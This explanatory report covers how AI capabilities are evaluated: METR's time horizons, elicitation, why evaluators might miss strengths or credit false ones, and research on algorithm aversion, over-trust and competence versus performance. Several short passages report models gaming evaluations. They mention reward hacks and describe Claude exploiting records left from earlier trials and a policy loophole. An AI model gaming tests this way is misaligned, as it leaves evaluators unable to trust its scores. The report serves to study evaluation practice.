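# Why evaluators notice AI weaknesses more readily than unexpected strengths

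## What counts as a capability deficit or a capability surplus?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and can write prose and computer code, answer questions and operate other software. Companies evaluate their models to decide whether to release them. Governments and independent researchers evaluate models to track the technology's progress and to find out whether a model has become dangerous.

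A capability deficit is an ability that a system lacks or has to a lower degree than people expected. A capability surplus is an ability that exceeds what the evaluator expected, the human comparison, or what the test can measure. Both terms depend on how evaluators arrive at a score and on what it means for a model to "have" an ability. Evaluators can miss an ability that a model has or credit it with one that it lacks. This report examines whether missed abilities are the more common error and what causes them.

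### From task to score

The basic terms are fairly settled. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, defines a task as a single problem with set inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at it. A grader marks the result right or wrong; it may be a person, an answer key, a test program or another model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A human baseline is the score a stated group of people reached on the same tasks.

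For longer tasks, evaluators place the model inside a scaffold, software that lets it use tools, keep notes and take many steps. They also set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write on one task, and therefore how much computing it can use. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques, including better prompts, access to a command line, and generating several answers and keeping the best.

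METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the nonprofit evaluates a new model. Staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, about a thousand runs in all. Afterwards they check whether the token budget was large enough and look for reward hacks, runs in which the model scored through a loophole without doing the task. Human reviewers settle the doubtful cases. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

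METR reports the result as a time horizon: the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. For most tasks METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the model's results. If t is the human time for a task, the predicted chance of success is

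P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t)),

where the fit supplies the numbers a and b. The chance is one half where a = b·log t, so the logarithm of the 50% horizon is a/b. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This does not mean that it worked for two hours, or that it had an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

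The figure depends on the tasks, the testing software and the human completion times, as well as on the model. When METR (2026) moved to a new task suite and new testing software, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, while estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though the models had not changed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raises the horizons by 28–47%. METR suspects that its horizons are instead too high, because its contractors lack the background knowledge of someone who does the work every day and so probably take longer.

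Equal steps on the time-horizon scale also don't mean equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

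### What it means to have a capability

A score measures a model's performance in a particular set-up. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, therefore separate the evaluated system from its operational context, which includes its settings, tools and computing budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, goes further, arguing that a capability claim that omits the method of elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. But "capability" refers to what a system can reliably do under suitable conditions, rather than what it did in one test.

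Philosophers often hold that a person can do something if she would succeed were she to try. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) similarly treats the abilities of artificial systems as dispositions to succeed. On the same analysis, a language model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the tasks it "tries".

In this sense, a model counts as trying to add two numbers if its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does. This implies nothing about an inner life. A model that has only memorized the answer to a published question will tend to repeat it when the numbers are altered, so its original correct answer was not evidence that it can add. A model that refuses the question has not tried, so its refusal is not evidence of inability. The phrase "some set of conditions" also allows for a model to have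 an ability that a given prompt or scaffold fails to bring out.

People may disagree about whether a model "can" do something partly because they measure reliability differently. Anthropic distinguishes pass@k, the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, from pass^k, the chance that it succeeds in all k. An agent that succeeds in 75% of single trials has a 98% chance of at least one success in three trials, but only a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. The 98% may be enough for a mathematician who can check each attempt, while an airline that lets the agent rebook its passengers cares about the 42%.

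### Three senses of surplus

A model shows a surplus over expectation when it does better than informed people predicted. One example involves tasks that models must answer without first writing out a chain of thought ("CoT"). Using data up to April 2026, a group of researchers gave a median forecast that the time horizon for such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028. In September 2026, the same group tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. This kind of surplus depends partly on the forecast, so a forecaster who had predicted enough progress would have recorded no surplus.

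A model has a surplus relative to humans when it outperforms a stated group of people on the same tasks. METR notes, for example, that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. Whether a model has a surplus depends heavily on which people it is compared with. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they resemble a new hire more than a colleague who already knows the project. Meertens and colleagues object to the phrase "human-level" because it presupposes a single dimension of comparison. A model can work faster than people but show worse judgment on the same task.

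A surplus over the test's range is ability that the test cannot measure because the model already gets nearly everything right. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% or more on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in the no-CoT study. The researchers calculated a horizon of 150 minutes from the existing short-answer tasks alone. They then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Their final range depends partly on that assumption.

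The same results show that a test can measure a weakness much more precisely than a strength. On KenKen, a number puzzle, Astra answered 15% of the questions correctly, and the researchers could narrow its horizon to between 7 and 25 seconds. On a task that requires looking up a chain of linked items, it made no errors, so the researchers could not set an upper limit on its horizon.

Longer tests have the same problem. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. By November it had added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who carried out that update, still say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting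 harder to measure.

A model may have a surplus in one of these senses but not another. It may beat every forecast and still perform below the human baseline. It may also get a perfect score, as everyone expected, on a test too easy to show how far its ability extends.

### Four possible outcomes

For any single ability, the model either has it or lacks it, and the evaluator either reports it or does not.

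| | Evaluator reports the ability | Evaluator does not report the ability |
|---|---|---|
| **Model has the ability** | Correct credit: the model solves new problems and the grader accepts the answers | Missed ability: the set-up holds the model back, the grader rejects a sound answer, or nobody runs a test |
| **Model lacks the ability** | False credit: the model passes through a loophole or repeats a stored answer | Correct denial: the model keeps failing under good conditions |

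Anthropic's guide describes a case of false credit, in which Claude gained an unfair advantage in some of the company's internal tests by examining records left over from earlier trials. In a nearly opposite case from the guide, Claude Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking under an airline's rules. It found a loophole in the policy and reached what Anthropic considers a better solution for the customer, but the grader marked it as a failure. The grader missed an ability if the task was meant to test how well the model solves customers' problems, but the failing grade may have been right if the task was meant to test whether the model keeps to the intent of a policy.

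A missing benchmark score is not evidence of a capability deficit or a surplus. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) warns funders against reading a missing score as a missing ability, since a model may work well without anyone having published a result for it. The study also cautions that a missing score does not show that the ability is present.

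When a published evaluation shows a deficit, the AI may lack the ability or the evaluators may have missed it, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

### Two asymmetries and a puzzle

The idea that evaluators notice weaknesses more readily than strengths combines two claims. The first is that people discover real weaknesses sooner than real strengths. The second is that they need less evidence to accept an apparent weakness than an apparent strength.

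A team could be biased in what it detects without being biased in how much proof it requires, and vice versa. Anthropic advises developers to aim capability tests at tasks that the agent struggles with, and to draw the first tasks from real failures. That is sensible advice for improving a product, but a team that follows it will tend to find weaknesses first, even if it requires the same proof for strengths and weaknesses. Another team might test very widely, check every surprising success for cheating, and record every failure without checking it. That team would require too little proof of weaknesses, though it might detect strengths just as readily. METR's procedure guards against this uneven standard of proof because its staff look for spurious failures as well as reward hacks.

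Either asymmetry is puzzling because a success should be stronger evidence than a failure. One sound success shows that a model can do something under some set of conditions, and further trials only establish how reliably it can do it. To show that the model cannot do it at all, an evaluator would have to rule out every other prompt, scaffold and budget, which no finite list of failures does.

A small calculation gives a sense of the difference. Suppose that a model with the ability succeeds in a fraction r of its trials, and that there is a probability q that the test is broken in a way that makes success impossible. Suppose also that a model without the ability practically never succeeds. Then n failures in a row are

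1 / (q + (1 − q)(1 − r)^n)

times as likely from a model that lacks the ability as from one that has it. With r at one half and q at one tenth, a single failure gives a ratio of about 1.8, and six failures give about 9. A hundred failures bring it to 10, and it can go no higher, because every trial shares the same possible fault. Now take a success, and let the task be a program that a model without the ability would get right once in a million attempts. One success is then 500,000 times as likely from a model that has the ability.

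The advantage shrinks when a model can easily succeed without the capability. On a question with four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, and with the same r the ratio for one success is only 2. Leaked answers and loopholes weaken it further, which is why the success has to be sound. Failures can also provide strong evidence of a deficit if they come from tests that do not share a fault. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, since the cause may be ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer, and infers a weakness only from consistent failure across similar items. Repeating one task provides much weaker evidence. In Anthropic's experience with the most advanced models, a task with no successes in a hundred trials is usually broken.

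Strengths should therefore be easier to establish than weaknesses, at least where answers are hard to fake. If evaluators nevertheless find weaknesses sooner, or believe in them more readily, something must be preventing them from seeing the strengths. A success can persuade evaluators only if the model has had the chance to produce it and a grader has recognised it. But it is disputable whether evaluators do notice weaknesses more readily, because the tidy, checkable tasks on which models do best can also make them look more capable than they are. Newsroom America reports, for example, that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

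## Do people react more strongly to AI errors than to AI successes?

People may find weaknesses first because mistakes make a stronger impression on them than correct answers do. Psychologists call this tendency negativity bias. *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001) reviewed research on relationships, emotions, learning and first impressions, and found that bad events usually had larger and longer-lasting effects than comparable good ones. *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (Rozin and Royzman, 2001) added that people tend to judge a mixture of good and bad as worse than the sum of its parts. For example, brief contact with a cockroach spoils a delicious meal, but contact with good food doesn't make a pile of cockroaches appetising. Similarly, a model that gives nine excellent answers and one foolish one might leave a worse impression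 than the average quality of its answers deserves.

Judgements of ability may be an exception. *Negativity and Extremity Biases in Impression Formation* (Skowronski and Carlston, 1989) concluded that people give bad acts more weight than good ones when judging morality, but often give good performances more weight than bad ones when judging ability. This is because clever people sometimes do stupid things, but people without the skill rarely solve a hard problem. If people judged AI models the same way, they would give more weight to a model's successes than to its failures.

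### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people punish machines for their mistakes. The algorithms it tested were simple statistical forecasting models. In three of the five studies, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers. The samples ranged from 206 to 1,036 people.

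Four of the studies randomly assigned people to one of four groups. The first group saw the model's forecasts alongside the true results, the second saw a human's forecasts alongside them, the third saw both, and the fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or the human's. The human was usually the participant, but in one study it was another person.

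The model did better in every study. Human forecasters made 15–29% more error than the model in forecasts about the students and 90–97% more in forecasts about the airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it outperform the human. Seeing the human's larger errors did not significantly reduce the share who chose the human. When Dietvorst and colleagues analyzed only the people who had seen the model outperform the human, the aversion remained significant in three of the four experiments.

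The participants had reason to lose some confidence in the model. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts guessed that the model would get the exact rank of about 30 of the 50 states. It got 6. People who had seen the model's forecasts guessed about 15, which was much closer but still far too high. They judged the model more accurately but made a worse choice, because their confidence in the human forecasts had hardly fallen. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

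Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference among people who received advice without seeing the adviser's record. In one of their experiments, 202 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph. All of them then received the same advice, 163 pounds, but the researchers told some that it came from other people and the rest that it came from an algorithm. Participants could then revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far they moved:

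weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A value of 0 means someone ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people. When the team asked active researchers in the field to predict the result of a similar experiment, the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

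The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the control groups of the earlier studies also chose the algorithm more often than the human, because they had not seen it make a mistake. In their own experiments, the preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. They also cite a 1999 study in which people continued to favour a computer's advice after seeing it err, so seeing a mistake does not always turn people against the advice.

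Recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, find a small average preference for humans. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 results from 119,358 people and found that people responded 0.15 standard deviations less favourably to AI than to a human doing the same job. Individual results ranged from −2.04 to +1.53, and newer studies showed less reluctance. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) reports an average of −0.21, and Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026) also found that customers respond somewhat less favourably to AI agents.

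People's preferences depend heavily on the task. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes an analysis of 163 studies in which people preferred AI only if they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. They tended to favour it for detecting fraud but not for therapy. Even in medicine, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) showed in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* that patients in an earlier study preferred the AI when they knew it outperformed the human.

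These averages are only indirect evidence about errors, because someone can dislike the idea of an AI therapist without having seen one make a mistake.

### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples and trained a small language model to predict when people would revise. For randomly paired questions, the predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

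People therefore do seem to react more often to errors. But this need not be a bias. Suppose that a user thinks a model will answer the first question correctly with probability p. If her beliefs are consistent, she cannot expect the answer to shift her estimate for the second question in a particular direction, so

p × (rise after a right answer) = (1 − p) × (fall after a wrong answer).

If p is 0.8, the fall must be four times as large as the rise, and if p is 0.1, the rise must be nine times as large as the fall. Someone who thinks highly of the model should therefore react strongly to its errors. As people come to expect more of AI, its errors should affect them more, even if they have no negativity bias. The figures of 46% and 32% measure how often people change their minds rather than by how much, so they cannot show whether people overreact.

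There is better evidence that people make mistakes when they use easy questions to predict performance on hard ones. In one example from Vafa and colleagues, a correct answer to a basic question about colour hardly affected expectations for a difficult chemistry question, while a wrong answer made people more likely to revise those expectations. This would be a sensible inference about a person, since someone who fails at the basics rarely succeeds at advanced work, but language models follow this pattern much less closely. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes that AI systems have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet can fail at elementary-school problems. Researchers at Apple found that several models did much worse on simple word problems when an irrelevant detail was added, such as that five of the kiwis being counted were smaller than average. Someone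 who judged AI by the kiwi problem would greatly underestimate its ability in competition mathematics.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people applied human notions of difficulty to a language model. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

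The same assumption can also make people expect too much. After seeing Llama-2, a 2023 model, solve an economics problem, participants raised their expectations for a basic arithmetic question, which it then got wrong. Vafa and colleagues also compared eight models by how well their performance matched people's expectations. GPT-4 came first for a user willing to rely on a model at 50% confidence, but last for one who required 99%, because people had become overconfident after seeing its good answers.

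Errors on easy tasks do not always affect people's behavior more than errors on hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were all on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy-task errors and 25 after hard-task errors, a difference that was not statistically significant, although the easy-task errors lowered people's stated expectations of AI more.

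The bids also suggest that people reacted too weakly to the additional errors. For someone who cares only about average winnings, a tool that works nine times in ten is worth 45 cents, and one that works half the time is worth 25. The value fell by 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6. The bids were low from the start, perhaps because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and doubted they would do it well. Every group saw at least one error, so the experiment cannot show how much the first error lowered the bids.

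*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) suggests that how hard people find a task is a useful but unsafe guide to whether a model will get it right. The study tested several families of models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Models made more errors on the tasks that people considered harder, but people could not rely on them completely even on the easiest tasks. Newer versions also often gave a wrong answer where older ones had avoided the question.

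Later models are far better, but their performance is still uneven across tasks. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was nearly perfect on some of the no-CoT benchmarks but failed most of the KenKen puzzles. Fithian's comparison of shorter and longer tasks also shows that the human effort a task requires can be a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed.

### The AI effect

Successes can also stop counting as signs of intelligence after people have accepted them. In *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of AI, Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics objected that this was not thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler suggested that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. This habit of redefining intelligence is called the AI effect.

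Chess is the standard example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program that could beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and a match in 1997, but it could only play chess. Hofstadter concluded that chess did not require thought in the way he had supposed.

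Deep Blue showed that a machine could be good at chess without the other abilities that go along with chess skill in people. Nobody who made this argument denied that the program played superb chess, so the AI effect is not by itself a failure to notice a capability. A critic who calls a language model "autocomplete on steroids" may likewise accept that it writes good essays and dispute only what that implies.

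But the AI effect can still distort an overall impression of AI. If people stop counting a task as requiring intelligence as soon as a machine can do it, the only tasks that still count will be ones that machines fail at. Anyone who judges AI by those tasks will find only weaknesses, however many abilities machines have gained.

### Galactica and ChatGPT

Two language models released in November 2022 had very different outcomes, though both invented facts and references. On 15 November, Meta put online a demonstration of Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers and reference works. Users soon posted examples of confident nonsense, including an encyclopedia article on the history of bears in space and citations of papers that did not exist. Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and it gained a million users within five days.

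Galactica and ChatGPT differed in too many ways for the comparison between them to support the common argument that critics noticed Galactica's errors and missed its abilities. Meta presented Galactica as a tool for organising scientific knowledge and writing scientific text, so a false citation was a failure at its main job. ChatGPT was a general assistant that people could use for poems, jokes or computer code, where a mistake often did no harm or was easy to correct in the next message. OpenAI had also trained it with human feedback to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. Both companies warned of false answers, but scientists were prominent among Galactica's first critics, while ChatGPT quickly reached a much broader public. Meta also withdrew the Galactica demonstration before users had much time to discover what it was good for.

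People did not always treat ChatGPT's errors as weaknesses. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) quotes a newspaper columnist who reported that ChatGPT could pass the bar exam, then presented its ability to lie as a further achievement, "even more difficult, more human." The study argues instead that a false output is a malfunction.

### Publicity and over-trust

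There is a strong case that people more often make the opposite mistake and credit AI with too much. The Yale Review observes that companies usually feature the benchmarks on which a new system beats its competitors. Users share answers that astonish them but have little reason to post about a slightly wrong date or a forgotten instruction. The public therefore sees an unusually impressive selection of what AI produces.

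This selection does not always favour success, as the bears in space show. A ridiculous failure can spread as widely as a brilliant answer. Surprise seems to be what matters, and it depends on what people expected, so ordinary failures disappear from view. Someone who follows AI only through the news could overestimate both how reliable it is and how stupid its mistakes are.

People who use AI themselves also overestimate it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimated the benefits of AI on simple tasks and used it more than they had predicted. Almost nobody said they would use it to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. More than a fifth used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday.

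*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a randomised trial that METR ran with experienced software developers and the AI tools of early 2025. The developers expected the tools to make them more than 20% faster and still believed afterwards that they had saved time, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have changed a lot since then, so newer ones may not cause the same slowdown, but the trial shows that even experts can work with an AI for hours without noticing that it is slowing them down.

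Incorrect output can also override a person's sound judgement. Qi and Wang describe research in which wrong AI readings led radiologists to misdiagnose cases they would otherwise have diagnosed correctly. Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine's advice automation bias. Fluent language probably makes it worse, because a chatbot's false answers are often as well written as its true ones. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people checking the models' answers often accepted wrong ones.

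Distrust and over-trust can exist in the same workforce. In a 2025 survey that Qi and Wang cite, 62% of employees considered AI significantly overhyped, while 86% admitted they were not using its tools to their full potential.

### Which reaction appears when

Whether people can see the errors seems to matter most. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the correct result after every forecast, so every mistake was visible. Chatbot users often can't check an answer this way and may never find out that it was wrong. People are therefore likely to judge AI harshly for its errors when feedback is quick and clear, and to trust it too much when its output is fluent and hard to verify.

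Aversion is also stronger when people compare an algorithm with their own judgement than with a stranger's. It weakens when they keep some control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion and found that they help modestly, with an overall effect of 0.23.

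Expertise does not reliably prevent either mistake. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals, who regularly make forecasts, gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. The professionals had not seen the algorithm fail, so they cannot have been reacting to its errors.

None of these experiments studied people who evaluate AI for a living. Like participants in the aversion experiments, professional evaluators see every mistake, because they check the AI's answers against an answer key. But they also count the successes, and a percentage score gives a foolish error no more weight than any other. Negativity bias is more likely to affect their other decisions, such as which results they investigate, which examples they put in a report and what they test next.

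## Does failing a test show that a model lacks the ability?

A model may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, so evaluators who count successes and failures evenly can still misread the failures. Linguists and psychologists face the same problem with people. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, how they use it on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may lose track of a long sentence without forgetting any grammar. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons of people and machines.

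*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Neither definition assumes that a machine "knows" anything. Performance can differ from competence, as when a student does well on a test by cheating, or panics and does badly on material they know.

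Psychologists who study people allow for both kinds of mismatch. According to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers who study language models use the distinction almost exclusively to discount successes. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that these researchers, in trying to avoid anthropomorphism (attributing human qualities to machines without good evidence), make the opposite error of holding models to human standards without justification. Their claim is an impression of the field rather than a count of papers, and there are exceptions, such as METR's search for spurious failures.

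### How a model can fail despite having the ability

Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of interfering factor. One is a task demand, which is something the test requires that is not part of the ability being tested. Infants of six to nine months will look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can talk, so a test that required them to speak would miss what they understand. Similarly, an arithmetic word problem tests reading as well as arithmetic.

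A model may also fail because the test limits how much computing it can do. Someone who cannot multiply two large numbers in her head may manage easily with pen and paper, and language models often do better when they can write out intermediate steps. Millière and Rathkopf also cite an experimental model that can repeat an internal calculation before it answers, without writing anything. It had to work out what was too big in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more, although only the amount of computing had changed.

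A model can also fail a test because another mechanism inside it interferes with the ability being tested. Researchers trained small networks to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. The networks first memorised the answers to the training problems and later developed a general method. For a while they still failed on new problems because the memorised answers interfered with that method. These networks learned only one task, so it is unclear how often this happens in large language models.

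Evaluators can also be unfair to a model that succeeds. Millière and Rathkopf use the term mechanistic chauvinism for the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from a person. But if a model's method of addition works on new numbers, the model can add, even if people don't use that method.

### Asking about grammar and measuring it

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compares two ways to test whether a model distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical English. Both use pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs".

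The researchers tested the model in the obvious way, by giving it both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and asking, "Which of the following two sentences is more grammatically correct in English?" The model passed if it gave the number of the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the other number.

The alternative is to compare the probabilities of the sentences themselves. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which may be parts of words.) The probability of a whole sentence is therefore

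P(sentence) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where w₁ to wₙ are its words. The two sentences about Rachelle are the same up to the last word, so the comparison depends almost entirely on whether the model finds "chair" or "chairs" more likely after "Rachelle had bought that". It passes if the grammatical sentence is more probable.

A model that can do this may still fail when asked, because it must also interpret the question, compare the two sentences and connect the result to a numeral. Hu and Frank presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always preferred "1" would score 50%, the same as guessing, even if it predicted grammatical English well.

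They tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Comparing probabilities generally produced higher scores than asking, and models in two of the five families scored close to 50% when asked. This difference tended to be smaller for larger models, so asking makes small models look further behind large ones than they are. The evidence for this trend was fairly weak for grammar (p = 0.046) and stronger for predicting the last word of a passage or completing a pattern of digits. The trend was not statistically significant for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer.

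The probability test uses the same sentences and tests the same grammar, so it is not more lenient. Hu and Frank describe a test with fewer extra demands as purer. But the right test depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone who wants a chatbot to correct her essays needs it to answer questions about grammar, so a failure to answer them is a real deficit for her.

### Trained people and untrained models

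Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) used probabilities in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, but their comparison with people had a different problem. They studied sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". The inner verb, "holds", must agree with "man", and the outer verb, "are", with "keys".

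They tested four sizes of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. When the sentences left out "near the cabinet", the largest model made almost no errors. When the sentences included those words and the inner verb's singular subject stood between two plural nouns, all four models got that verb right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. The models still did better than chance on the outer verb.

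The human results came from an earlier experiment in Italian. People also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but stayed above chance. GPT-2 did better than people on the shorter sentences. The paper's abstract mentions this strength, but its title mentions only the weakness.

The people had received instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models saw the test sentences with no introduction. Andrew Lampinen (2023) therefore gave language models a prompt with a few examples. Millière and Rathkopf report that the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the human participants had faced. Lampinen also re-examined the human results and, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), found that people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they saw the difficult structures, even after training.

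The examples seem more likely to have shown the models what kind of sentence to expect, as the training did for people, than to have taught them something new. A handful of sentences can hardly teach English verb agreement to a model that did not already know most of it. A fair comparison should place similar extra demands on people and models, even if it does not treat them identically.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

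It is harder to say whether a failure is excusable when the extra demand is closely tied to the ability being tested. For example, if ABC changes to ABE, then MNO should change to MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) found that language models could match or beat average human performance on analogies of this kind.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then changed the order of the alphabet. If the new alphabet began X, L, G, T, B, for instance, the same rule would turn XLG into XLB. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the new problems required counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models could not do reliably without a tool, such as one that runs code.

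The reply is reasonable up to a point. A model could recognise that the last letter moves forward two places and then land on the wrong letter. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people must keep count too, but may find this easier because they can look back at the printed alphabet. Still, Lewis and Mitchell wanted to know whether models could apply a familiar relation in an unfamiliar setting, and keeping track of the new order is arguably part of doing so. Evaluators could separate the explanations by asking a model to state the rule and giving it the counting problem by itself. A model that states the rule correctly but miscounts has understood the analogy, but poor counting would not explain why a model proposes the wrong rule.

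### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a paper by researchers at Apple set off a much larger dispute. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution.

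The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that size they also began to write less working, although they had plenty of token budget left. Giving them the solution method did not help. The Apple team suggested that reasoning models might be meeting fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, argued that the tests were at fault. In another of the puzzles, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the scoring counted every answer to those versions as a failure.

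Lawsen also argued that the models reached their output limit, or stopped early to avoid very long answers. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens at ten tokens a move, which is five times the Apple team's limit. When Lawsen asked for a short computer program that would print the moves, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were too few trials for firm statistics. But this explanation fits the smaller puzzles poorly. Lawsen estimated that the limit allowed solutions for up to 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed with fewer than nine.

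The Apple team then removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. They pointed out that with eight disks, models typically made their first wrong move after about 40 of the 255 required moves, long before they ran out of space. Most models also failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

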